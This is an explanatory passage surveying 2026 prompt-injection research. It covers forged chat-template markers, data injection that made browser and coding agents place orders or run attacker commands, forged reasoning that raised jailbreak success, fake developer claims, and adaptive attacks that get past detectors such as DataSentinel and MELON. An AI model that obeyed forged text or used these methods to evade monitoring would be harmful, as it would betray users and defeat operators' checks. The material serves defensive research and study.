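| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

The gap is between 39 and 66 points on three of the four model families. For these models, most of the attack's strength comes from the reserved token rather than the marker's appearance. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, a forged marker without its reserved token is less effective than plain text.

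The extra tokens made almost no difference. The control stayed within 1.7 points of the unaltered attack for every model and aim. The researchers also moved the extra pieces right up to the marker, drew new samples of cases, and ran the models on different software, and the large gaps remained.

Splitting the markers also weakened the attack on AgentDojo, where the agent has to carry out the attacker's whole goal. The success rate fell by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS it fell by 3.5 to 15.3 points, depending on the tasks, which is far less than on InjecAgent, partly because the attack succeeds less often on AgentDojo to begin with. In the banking tasks, for example, splitting the markers cut the success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, a modest drop in points that still removes about two-thirds of the successes.

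### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Qwen3-8B was almost as easy to fool with split markers. It mostly responded to how they looked. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points, but the same change had much less effect on the other models tested.

Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this reasoning off and reran the direct-harm cases, the attack with reserved markers became slightly more successful, while the success rate of the attack with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The identity gap between the two attacks grew from 8 points to 50. Apparently, the model needs to reason to recognize the start of a new message from split markers, but not from the reserved token.

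Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and reported no effect. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. But they had selected cases where the attack already worked, and on Zhan's cases, selected the same way, this probability was above 99% every time, which left little room to detect an effect. When Zhan and colleagues counted completed attacks instead, splitting the markers into characters lowered the attack success rate by 54 percentage points on the same model.

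The 8-point figure for Qwen3-8B therefore depends on how the marker is split and on whether the model reasons first. The larger gaps on the other models depend less on the method.

### What the model learned about the marker

To find out what the reserved token contributes, Zhan and colleagues changed only the vectors at the marker positions and left the tokens themselves in place. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original vector and 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker. It succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different reserved token, one that marks tool calls, and 98.4% with the vector of the nearest ordinary token, so the attack doesn't need that exact marker, or even a reserved token. On Qwen3-8B, only another reserved token's vector kept the attack as effective as the original.

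The researchers suggest that models learn this during the training that turns a base model into a chat model. In that training, reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries, so their vectors can come to signal that someone new is speaking and may have instructions. The researchers compared three base models with their chat versions. All three chat versions preferred the attacker's tool more when the markers were reserved, by widely varying amounts, but none of the base models did. Training a model to respect message boundaries thus also seems to make forged boundaries more convincing.

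### Encoding outside markers as ordinary text

If the attack depends so heavily on the reserved token, the direct fix is to prevent outside text from producing one. Hugging Face's tokenizers already have an option to treat special-token strings as ordinary text. The harness must still encode its own markers normally, so it has to track which parts of the prompt come from outside.

The option affects only the added tokens that a tokenizer's configuration file labels as special, and developers often leave the markers for tool calls and tool results unlabelled. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 of the models, the option left tool or reasoning markers untouched and gave no error message.

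An attacker can use these markers to end the real tool result and start a fake one. On the four tested models that have such markers, the identity gap for this forgery was 9.4 to 19.9 points. Its success rates were 18 to 51 points lower than those of a forged system message, but it arrives through the channel agents use to read outside text.

Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that encodes trusted and untrusted text separately and doesn't search the untrusted text for reserved strings, so forged markers there are encoded as ordinary text. It needs no retraining and produces the same tokens as before on normal text. It changed nothing in 545 harmless AgentDojo tool outputs, and the researchers found no significant effect on how often agents completed their tasks. This looks like an easy precaution for developers who run their own models.

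This defence doesn't stop an attacker who knows about it. Zhan and colleagues searched for altered markers that contain no reserved token, and the best ones had success rates within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack's. Against Llama-3.1, the success rate was 92.2%, compared with 98.0% without the defence. On three of the four models, the best replacements were ordinary tokens whose vectors were close to those of the reserved tokens, which fits the result of the vector swap. MetaBreak, a 2026 study of jailbreaks, found that attackers can also evade filters that look for exact marker strings.

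The encoder stops text copied from a public template, but an attacker with the model's files can look for a substitute. An attacker who can't inspect the model's vectors would probably have more trouble finding one. The experiments cover only open-weight models on the researchers' own servers.

### Forging data instead of instructions

A forged marker makes outside text look like an instruction from someone with authority. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that makes a stranger's text look like a fact supplied by the software, without changing the user's instructions.

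When an agent opens an email, for instance, the mail tool returns a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The mail service fills in the sender, so the agent has some reason to trust that field, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. Only punctuation separates the two fields in the tool result. If the body contains text that looks like a second record with a colleague as the sender, the model may conclude that the colleague sent a separate email.

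Choi and colleagues write the model's input as an instruction I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U. The attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted data, and ‖ means that two pieces are joined. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instruction:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data:

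LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

In the second case, the agent is still doing what the user asked, so a defence that checks for injected instructions or a change of task has little to detect.

The researchers demonstrated three versions on real products. In the first, a review on a shopping page contained a fake "Read More" button with the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. This could lead Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, which can all operate web pages, to place an order while summarising reviews. The attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers.

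The other two versions worked against the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, the attacker made a GitHub comment look like it came from the project's maintainer, so an agent told to apply the maintainer's fix ran the attacker's command instead. In the other, the attacker described a proposed code change and included a fake record of the agent fetching and reading harmless code. The agent then recommended merging the real, malicious code without reading it. The usual approval prompts did not reliably prevent these attacks.

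### Punctuation that no parser would accept

Forged punctuation can mislead a language model even when it is incorrect. Many tools return data in JSON, a format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate fields. When a tool puts an email into JSON, it adds a backslash before each quotation mark in the body to show that the mark is part of the content. Ordinary programs follow this rule exactly, but a language model often treats the altered mark as the end of the field.

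Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases, using questions such as "Who wrote the first comment?" An attack counted as successful if the model answered with the attacker's data. Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON and 33.3% to 100% of the time on web pages.

Forged markers with backslashed quotation marks worked on GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of the JSON cases, and replacing the quotation marks with dollar signs lowered that only to 38.8%. Correct punctuation mattered more on web pages, where markers that copied it worked every time on GPT-5.2, while those with the wrong punctuation worked in 20.0% to 53.3% of cases.

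The forgery's structure also mattered. On JSON, a complete fake record worked far more often than loose fake fields, which succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which fields a tool returns and in what order, but doesn't need to get the punctuation exactly right. This information is easy to get for the GitHub attacks because GitHub publishes the code of the tools that the coding agents use.

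The researchers then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2, where the injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. AgentDojo's existing instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the same agent. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since the older attacks are well known and the researchers designed the new ones for this test. Even so, a model that resists familiar injected commands can still be fooled about who sent an email.

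Most of the added defences helped only partly, and one detector of injected instructions flagged none of the 108 attacks. Only strict tracking of where every piece of data came from stopped them all, but it cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 86.5% to 36.5%.

Special encoding for reserved tokens wouldn't help much against the email and web-page forgeries, which use ordinary punctuation. Removing that punctuation from outside text cut the JSON attack's success rate to 3.0% or less. But accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because links and file paths need the same characters. Reserved markers are easier to neutralise because harmless text rarely contains them.

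OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' report. In July 2026, The Hacker News knew of no public reports of the attack being used outside research, and Woohyuk Choi told the publication that his team hadn't heard of any released or planned fix.

### Where these attacks fit in PIAtlas

Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, classifies prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the requested action or how the text is delivered. In its six classes, the attacker manipulates the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason to comply, the situation presented to the model, or the form of the response.

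Forged markers fall under Structural Spoofing, the class of attacks that fake the source of text. Its five techniques are fake delimiters, control tokens, text disguised as structured data, fabricated dialogue and counterfeit tool results. An attack can belong to several classes. Claiming in ordinary prose to be the user's boss is Social Engineering, but adding a fake system label to the claim makes it Structural Spoofing as well. ChatInject uses control tokens, and its longer variant adds fabricated dialogue. The persuasion in that dialogue would also count as Social Engineering.

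Agent data injection is harder to classify. A fake email record or tool result matches the techniques listed under Structural Spoofing, but Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection as text built so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority, and a mislabelled button isn't an instruction.

Damianakis and Psounis found Structural Spoofing in 35% of 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. The share was 76% in a sample of 4,000 entries from LLMail-Inject, a competition where people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. These figures reflect what attackers tried, and most competition entries failed. Structural Spoofing also includes tags that attackers made up, so the 76% isn't the share that copied a published template.

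## Why do models obey text that only sounds authoritative?

Many of the competition entries that Damianakis and Psounis counted used tags the entrants had invented. An invented tag isn't in the model's vocabulary, so no tokenizer will turn it into a reserved token. Role labels written in ordinary words don't become reserved tokens either, yet an injection with such labels worked on Llama-3.1 in more than half of the cases that Zhan and colleagues tested. Models must therefore infer who is speaking partly from the text itself.

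Ye and colleagues argue that models identify the role of a piece of text, such as a user's message or their own reasoning, mainly by how it reads. Text that imitates a role would then get that role's authority, even if it is marked as something else.

A model can also resist an attack without identifying where the text came from, because the request resembles attacks it was trained on. Ye and colleagues think most current resistance works this way, which would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against people who keep trying new attacks.

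### Role probes

To test their account, the researchers needed to find out which role a model assigns to a piece of text without asking the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read one particular fact from those numbers.

Ye and colleagues trained their role probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model. They put every passage, unchanged, inside the markers for each role in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), so only the markers could account for differences between the hidden states. In real conversations, user text has both the user's marker and a user's style, so the probe could have learned to detect either.

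At each layer, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that gives a probability for each role. They left out the hidden states of the markers themselves. For a token t with hidden state h_t, they define

CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual term for a model's written-out reasoning. Userness and Toolness are the equivalent probabilities for the user and tool roles. The researchers accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real conversations, although its training data contained none.

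### One conversation with right, missing and wrong markers

The first test used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers in place, the tokens in the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness. When the researchers removed every marker, the average was 83%. They then put the entire conversation inside a single user message, as an attacker might. The reasoning still scored 85% for CoTness and only 2% for Userness.

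The probes were trained to detect only the effect of markers on a hidden state, so a high score on unmarked text means that its style has much the same effect. The third condition suggests that style has more influence than markers when the two conflict.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on four open-weight models with 200 conversations. User-written text scored between 84% and 99.7% for Userness under the user marker. It still scored between 76% and 88% under the tool marker, where it should have scored close to zero.

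A probe shows what information a hidden state contains, but the model doesn't necessarily act on that information. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

### Forged reasoning

If a model recognizes its own reasoning by style, an outsider who copies that style should be able to pass off a conclusion as the model's own. Ye and colleagues tested this on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For each request, another language model wrote a passage in the target's reasoning style that concluded the request was acceptable. The target received the request and the passage in one user message. The attacker had one attempt per request.

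Adding the forged passage raised attack success rates on six OpenAI models from between 0% and 4% to an average of about 60%. With the passage, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17% to 52% of the time against three versions of GPT-5.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. A model that was assessing a stranger's argument should have rejected the absurd reasons.

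Style strongly affected whether the attacks worked. Rewriting each forged passage in normal prose with the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, and changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. Attacks in the group with the lowest CoTness succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 90% of the time.

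This is the best evidence for the role-confusion account, because the style changed while the argument stayed the same. It doesn't fully establish the mechanism, because the researchers altered the text rather than the hidden states, so style might also affect obedience in some other way. The OpenAI models are now more than a year old, and Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to spot this particular pattern. The attack also depends little on published formats, since imitating a model's reasoning requires samples of that reasoning rather than its chat template.

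### A command in a web page

The researchers also attacked agents that had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. On its own, the command succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When they added forged reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

In another experiment, which used no forged reasoning, Ye and colleagues put the same command into 212 different frames, including plain statements about who was speaking, message headers from other models' templates, and neutral filler. They made 1,000 attempts on an agent running gpt-oss-20b and measured the Userness of the command's tokens, excluding the frame's. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

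The command was the same in every frame, so the frame must have caused the difference in results. Userness also predicted success after the researchers controlled for the role each frame declared, so the probe was measuring more than the declared role.

Frames that declared the command to be the user's made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. However, the five highest-scoring frames all imitated chat markup rather than using plain sentences. Markup is formatting rather than writing style, so these results fit the general idea of role confusion better than the narrower claim that style dominates.

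### Content and structure

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of cue separately. Content cues are the meaning and style of a message. Structure cues are whatever surrounds the message, such as markers, role names and formatting.

In principle, a model could track roles without error. As long as the server keeps reserved tokens out of outside text, each passage has the role named after the most recent reserved opening marker. The researchers prove that a transformer (the standard design for language models) needs only two layers to apply this rule.

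Ordinary training gives a model little reason to rely only on the reserved token to identify the source of a message. In normal conversations, text that reads like a user's message also follows a user marker, so a model can correctly identify the source from the content, from anything that resembles a marker, or from the reserved token alone. These methods give different answers only when someone forges a message, which rarely happens in the training data unless developers add such attacks on purpose.

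To see which cues models use, Edelman and colleagues gave them a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They call this setting "Who Said What", and it has two versions:

- **Misleading content:** the researchers merged several real messages into one, so that text in the style of one role sat inside a message from another. There were no fake markers.
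- **Fake structure:** they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the speaker, and surrounded part of a message with imitation markers. They tried several styles of marker and kept the most effective one for each model.

Misleading content rarely deceived Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 tended to be deceived more by content than by structure. Qwen3.5-27B answered every question correctly on ordinary conversations and incorrectly on both misleading content and imitations of its own markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't establish a fixed balance between the influence of content and structure for any model.

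Asking a model where text came from also doesn't directly measure its behaviour. In a related test, however, models misattributed part of a tool result only when it came from an injection that had worked on them, so the question seems to be a reasonable measure of what drives obedience.

### Injected requests and genuine ones

An attack can fail because the model recognizes the forgery, or because it wouldn't carry out the request no matter who asked. To distinguish these cases, Edelman and colleagues drew more than a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks per model from AgentDojo's office environment. In the control, the real user asked for the attacker's task after the agent had finished the first one. In the attack, a tool result contained a forged exchange in which the agent replied and the user then made the same request.

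The table shows how often each model carried out the attacker's task. The last column is the rate for the injected request as a percentage of the rate for the genuine one.

| Model | Injected request | Genuine request | Injected as a share of genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
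| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

For Claude Opus 5, the calculation is 29.7 ÷ 28.6 ≈ 1.04, or about 104%. (The published 103.6% presumably comes from unrounded rates.) The model obeyed the forged user slightly more often than the real one, but the researchers say the difference is within the margin of error, so Opus 5 seems to have treated the two alike. It declined or failed about 70% of the attacker's tasks in both conditions. Its resistance therefore came from what the request asked for rather than from recognizing who had sent it.

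A ratio near 100% therefore indicates successful impersonation, not danger. Sonnet 5 has a much lower ratio than Opus 5, yet it carried out more of the injected tasks. The rates are still far above the 0.2% that Choi and colleagues recorded for AgentDojo's stock attacks on an agent based on GPT-5.2, although the two set-ups differ in more than the attack.

The researchers also built a simpler set of tasks in which the attacker's requests came from the same pool as the user's, so there was less reason to refuse them. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five of the six models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 5. It succeeded 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though that model showed almost no resistance on AgentDojo.

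Edelman and colleagues gave the attacker an unusual advantage in these tests by letting its text through unescaped. Tools often escape certain characters in outside text, as JSON does with backslashes, which makes a forged message look less authentic. The server still prevented the attacker's text from producing reserved tokens.

They then repeated the AgentDojo test on two models with stricter formatting. With the benchmark's default format, GPT-5.4's ratio was 86.6%, while the attack failed on Opus 5. With JSON and escaped characters, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5 runs from 75.6% to 91.8%, lower than in the unescaped test but still high. Escaping can evidently stop this attack in one format but barely weaken it in another.

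### Style, reserved token or both?

The three accounts of why forged messages work seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues conclude that style matters more than markers. Zhan and colleagues find that the reserved token accounts for most of a forged marker's effect in three of four model families. Edelman and colleagues report that the effect comes from a mixture of cues that varies between models.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group compared. Ye and colleagues put the style of a passage in conflict with the genuine marker at the start of its message. Zhan and colleagues changed only the tokens, not the characters, so style could not affect their main measure. Their forged marker also came just before the attacker's instruction. Both findings can be true, because a model could disregard a genuine marker further back and still respond to a forged one nearby.

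The groups also studied different models, with no overlap in their main results. Zhan and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own servers, where a forged marker could arrive as a reserved token. In the AgentDojo tests by Edelman and colleagues, forged markers reached the models only as ordinary text, yet the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 and Opus 5. The attack therefore doesn't require a reserved token, though one may help a great deal when an attacker can get it to the model.

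It is less clear why split markers worked so much better on the newer models. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to carrying out the attack correctly. Their forgery imitated a whole exchange, with a user's request followed by a fake tool call and its result, while the other study used a short fixed block containing a system message. Reasoning may also contribute. Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B could make up for a missing reserved token by reasoning about the text, and larger models may be better at this. Outsiders can't easily check because services that accept only text don't let them choose the tokens.

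The studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues read hidden states, Zhan and colleagues mostly counted the next tool call, and Edelman and colleagues compared completed tasks with what the same model would do for a real user. A strong internal signal doesn't always lead to action. Even in the group with the highest Userness, 30% of the attacks failed.

The mixed account fits the current evidence best. It is consistent with the results for both Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is rarely deceived by misleading content alone, and the models for which reserved tokens make a difference of 50 points or more. But it is the least precise of the three accounts because it doesn't predict which cues a new model will rely on.

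### "This message is from the developer"

The simplest way to claim authority is to state it in a sentence. Such claims can influence a model even when nothing supports them, but most of the evidence comes from harmless conflicts between instructions.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data field. They put the operator's instruction either in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or in a user message under a line calling it the operator's policy. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, the models followed the operator's instruction over later ones more often when it was in the labelled user message than when it was in the real system message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in all 26 model versions,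 counting reasoning on and off separately.

This means that a written label can influence a model at least as much as the role it names. An attacker's label might not work as well, because these instructions were harmless and gave the models no reason for suspicion. Order also had a large effect. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time.

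Laddha and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments on claims of status. Geng and colleagues found that saying in an ordinary user message that a chief executive required something influenced models more than the system role did. Kumar and Chopra attached a note from a "verified source" to a wrong answer in a trivia test. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers.

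Models are more careful when someone asks them outright to confirm an identity. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user had helped to develop them. All five declined to accept this without proof. The researchers then asked each assistant to devise its own test of the claim. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that knowledge couldn't prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama set technical questions, judged the answers and accepted the user as a developer.

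The impostor's answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations. The documentation helped the impostor even though it revealed no secrets, because the assistants mistook technical knowledge for proof of authority. None of them had a record to check the answers against.

The consequences seem to have been limited. Qwen and Mistral said that the user's new status brought no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal sensitive details such as server names. But the first two were describing their own permissions, and the researchers didn't observe any assistant using a tool on the false developer's behalf. The study is also small, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

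### Why a written rule isn't enough

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to distrust unsupported claims of authority, and a developer can put the same warning in a prompt. But a model can apply a rule about outside text only if it recognizes that the text came from outside. In one agent attack that Ye and colleagues reproduce in full, the user had explicitly warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it wasn't allowed to upload secrets, but then accepted the forged reasoning and uploaded them.

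A model may also fail to identify the developer's own warning as coming from the developer. The same researchers inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly marked, 100 tokens into a series of scrambled conversations. The probe gave it only about a 5% probability of being system text, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. On that model, at least, early position matters more than the system marker.

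Perceiving roles correctly doesn't guarantee obedience either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of the conflicts, yet its internal state still contained a readable signal about resolving them. This counts against treating every failure as role confusion. Probe scores for the system and user roles did help Ye and colleagues predict when gpt-oss-20b would side with the user, but the accuracy score was 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which leaves plenty for other causes to explain.

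Models don't reliably follow a ranking of instructions even when the prompt states it. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lowest number wins. Even with only two levels, every model followed the rule in fewer than 95% of its usable replies. Reasoning helped the Qwen models. In the tests with two conflicting instructions, a keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of them mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so a reader would seldom know that anything had gone wrong.

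The false developer case shows the same gap between stating a rule and applying it. Qwen and Mistral correctly explained that a conversation couldn't establish who the user was, but then accepted one as proof of identity. Abbas and Xu therefore recommend that an application take a user's identity only from a component outside the model, and never let the model's dialogue create or change it.

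## How can an attacker fake an output that a check requires?

Software that treats a model's phrase or verdict as proof that the model did its job makes much the same mistake as the assistants that accepted Abbas and Xu's impostor. A required output is good evidence that the model did its job only if a hijacked model would be unlikely to produce it.

The strength of the proof is a ratio. Let E be the required output. Seeing E changes the odds that the model is working normally, rather than for an attacker, as follows:

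odds after E = odds before E × Pr(E | normal) ÷ Pr(E | hijacked)

If a normal model produces E 99% of the time and a hijacked model produces it 1% of the time, seeing E multiplies the odds that the model is normal by 99. If both produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and seeing E doesn't change those odds.

Publishing the form of an output tends to push this ratio towards 1. A random fault rarely produces a well-formed approval, so a format check is good at catching crashes and garbled replies. But an attacker who knows the format a recruiter's software requires can ask the model to produce it. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to know the format, because the developer's prompt already specifies it. In OpenAI's example, the spammer only has to get the model to answer no instead of yes.

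### Known-answer detection

Some defences use a second model to check outside text before the main model reads it. In known-answer detection, the software gives this detector a small task with an answer that the software already knows:

1. The software makes up a random string, such as seven letters. This is a per-request secret, a value made afresh for each request that an attacker can't know in advance.
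2. It tells the detector to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the untrusted text.
3. If the reply contains the string, the text goes on to the main model. If not, the software flags the text as contaminated.

With g for the detector, s(k) for the instruction containing the secret k, and x for the untrusted text, the rule is:

flag x if k does not appear in g(s(k) ‖ x)

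The idea is that an instruction capable of hijacking the main model should also distract the detector, so the detector's failure to repeat the string signals an attack.

A model without special training makes a poor detector of injections. The open-weight model Mistral-7B, for example, flagged between 79% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the task. *DataSentinel* (2025) presents a detector trained for the job. The training alternates between finding injections that the detector misses and adjusting the detector to catch them while keeping false alarms low. The trained detector flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of attacks.

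These results didn't depend on keeping the design secret. *DataSentinel* assumes an attacker who knows the wording of the detector's instruction and lacks only the string. In its own tests with adaptive attacks, the detector usually missed no more than 6% of them. The exception was when the application's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where the detector missed 87%. This resembles the spam and CV cases, where the attacker wants the software to do its usual task but give a different answer.

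### Why a random string wasn't enough

There are about 8 billion strings of seven letters (26⁷), so an attacker has no real chance of guessing the right one. But the detector can't repeat a string that isn't in its prompt, so the software has to put the string there, next to the attacker's text. An attacker who hijacks the detector can therefore make it return the string without knowing what the string is.

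The detector can therefore miss an attack in two ways. It may ignore the planted instruction and do its own task, with probability ε₁, although the main model could still fall for the same text. Or it may obey a planted instruction that also leads it to return the string. If ε₂ is the probability that it obeys, and the attacker has written the text with the scheme in mind, the total is:

Pr(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

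Training lowers ε₁ by making the detector more easily distracted by planted instructions, which tends to raise ε₂. Stock attacks don't reveal any increase in ε₂ because they don't tell the detector to return the string, so a detector that obeys them raises the alarm.

Later in 2025, researchers tried a handwritten attack designed for this weakness, which required no access to the detector's weights and no automated search. They gave DataSentinel's trained detector 600 contaminated texts for each of seven kinds of attacker task. It caught only about 1.5% to 13% of the texts for six of the tasks, and 53.5% for summarisation, a task used in its training.

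After passing the detector, the text also had to make the main model produce the attacker's answer. Counting only texts that did both, the success rate reached 88% on Claude Sonnet 4 when the attacker's task was sentiment analysis. When the task was summarisation, the score was at most about 14% on any of the four main models tested.

Training made the detector miss more of the texts contaminated by this attack. The trained version missed between 46.5% and 98.7% of them, while plain Mistral-7B missed at most 12%. However, the plain model flagged nearly every text, including clean ones, so its low miss rate overstates how well it detects the attack.

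The main experiments used one fixed string, so the researchers also tested 500 random ones. In 94.8% of cases, the detector returned the string and still followed the attacker's instruction, so a better random number generator wouldn't help.

The contaminated texts contained only the attacker's own material, which favoured the attacker. This is realistic for a CV or a product review, which one person writes in full. The results are weaker evidence about attacks that hide a single line in someone else's long report.

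### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 1% of incoming texts are contaminated and the detector passes 99% of the clean ones. Let d be the share of contaminated texts that it catches. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a text is contaminated even though it passed:

Pr(contaminated | pass) = 0.01 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.01 × (1 − d) + 0.99 × 0.99]

If the detector catches 99% of attacks, the risk after a pass is 0.0001 ÷ 0.9802, or about 0.01%, which is roughly a hundredth of what it was. If the detector catches 1.5%, the risk after a pass is 0.00985 ÷ 0.98995, or 0.995%, which is almost unchanged.

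The table shows what happens to a million texts, of which 10,000 are contaminated.

| Situation | Attacks caught | Contaminated texts that pass | Chance of contamination after a pass | Chance of contamination after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock attacks only | 99% | 100 | 0.01% | 50% |
| One attack in ten uses the informed method | 89.25% | 1,075 | 0.11% | 47% |
| Informed attacks, average of the seven tasks | 13.3% | 8,670 | 0.88% | 12% |
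| Informed attacks, worst case | 1.5% | 9,850 | 0.995% | 1.5% |

The second row assumes that the detector catches 1.5% of the informed attacks and 99% of the others. Even then, the risk after a pass is more than ten times what it was with stock attacks alone, so a few attackers who have read about the scheme can undo most of its benefit. Over 90% of the attacks that get through are informed ones.

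The last column assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%. The trained detector raised no false alarms on six of its seven tasks, so its flags may be more reliable than these figures suggest. A developer could reasonably block flagged text, but shouldn't give the main model more freedom just because the detector hasn't flagged a text.

### Other attacks and possible repairs

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a separate break of DataSentinel by an attacker model trained to swap one task for another. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The application's task was sentiment analysis and the attacker's was spam detection, or the other way round. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and DataSentinel failed in every case. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*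 (2026) describes another method, in which an attacker who has the detector's weights runs an automated search for a short ending that gets an injection past the detector.

Checks that don't rely on secret strings can also fail this way. In the same tests, *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attack success rates above 90% against three detectors trained to recognise injections and 71% against a fourth.

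MELON, another defence, relies on a hidden task rather than a hidden string. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user. An automated search beat this check in 76% of cases with no information about the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. Publication helped the attacker, but most of the success didn't depend on it. The search could also learn about the defence by seeing the results of its attempts and revise its text accordingly.

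Known-answer detection is hard to repair by training the detector on the attacks that beat it. The detector would have to obey planted instructions in general but disobey those that ask for the string, and an attacker can word those in countless ways. Keeping the detector's instruction private would make attacks harder, but the string would still be in the prompt.

Another option is to check every slice of the text separately, in case one contains the injection without its disguise. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 continuous slices, so this soon becomes impractical. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a more efficient method for locating and removing an injection, which splits the text into segments and uses a detector based on DataSentinel to find the injected part. Its tests include an adaptive attack designed for DataSentinel. No published version of known-answer detection seems to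 fix the original problem.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that such defences check a visible sign that can stay intact while the attack goes ahead. They tested existing defences on a small Qwen3 model. The most successful stock attack on each defence worked in 21.7% of cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked in 41.8%. The true difference is probably smaller, because they ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.

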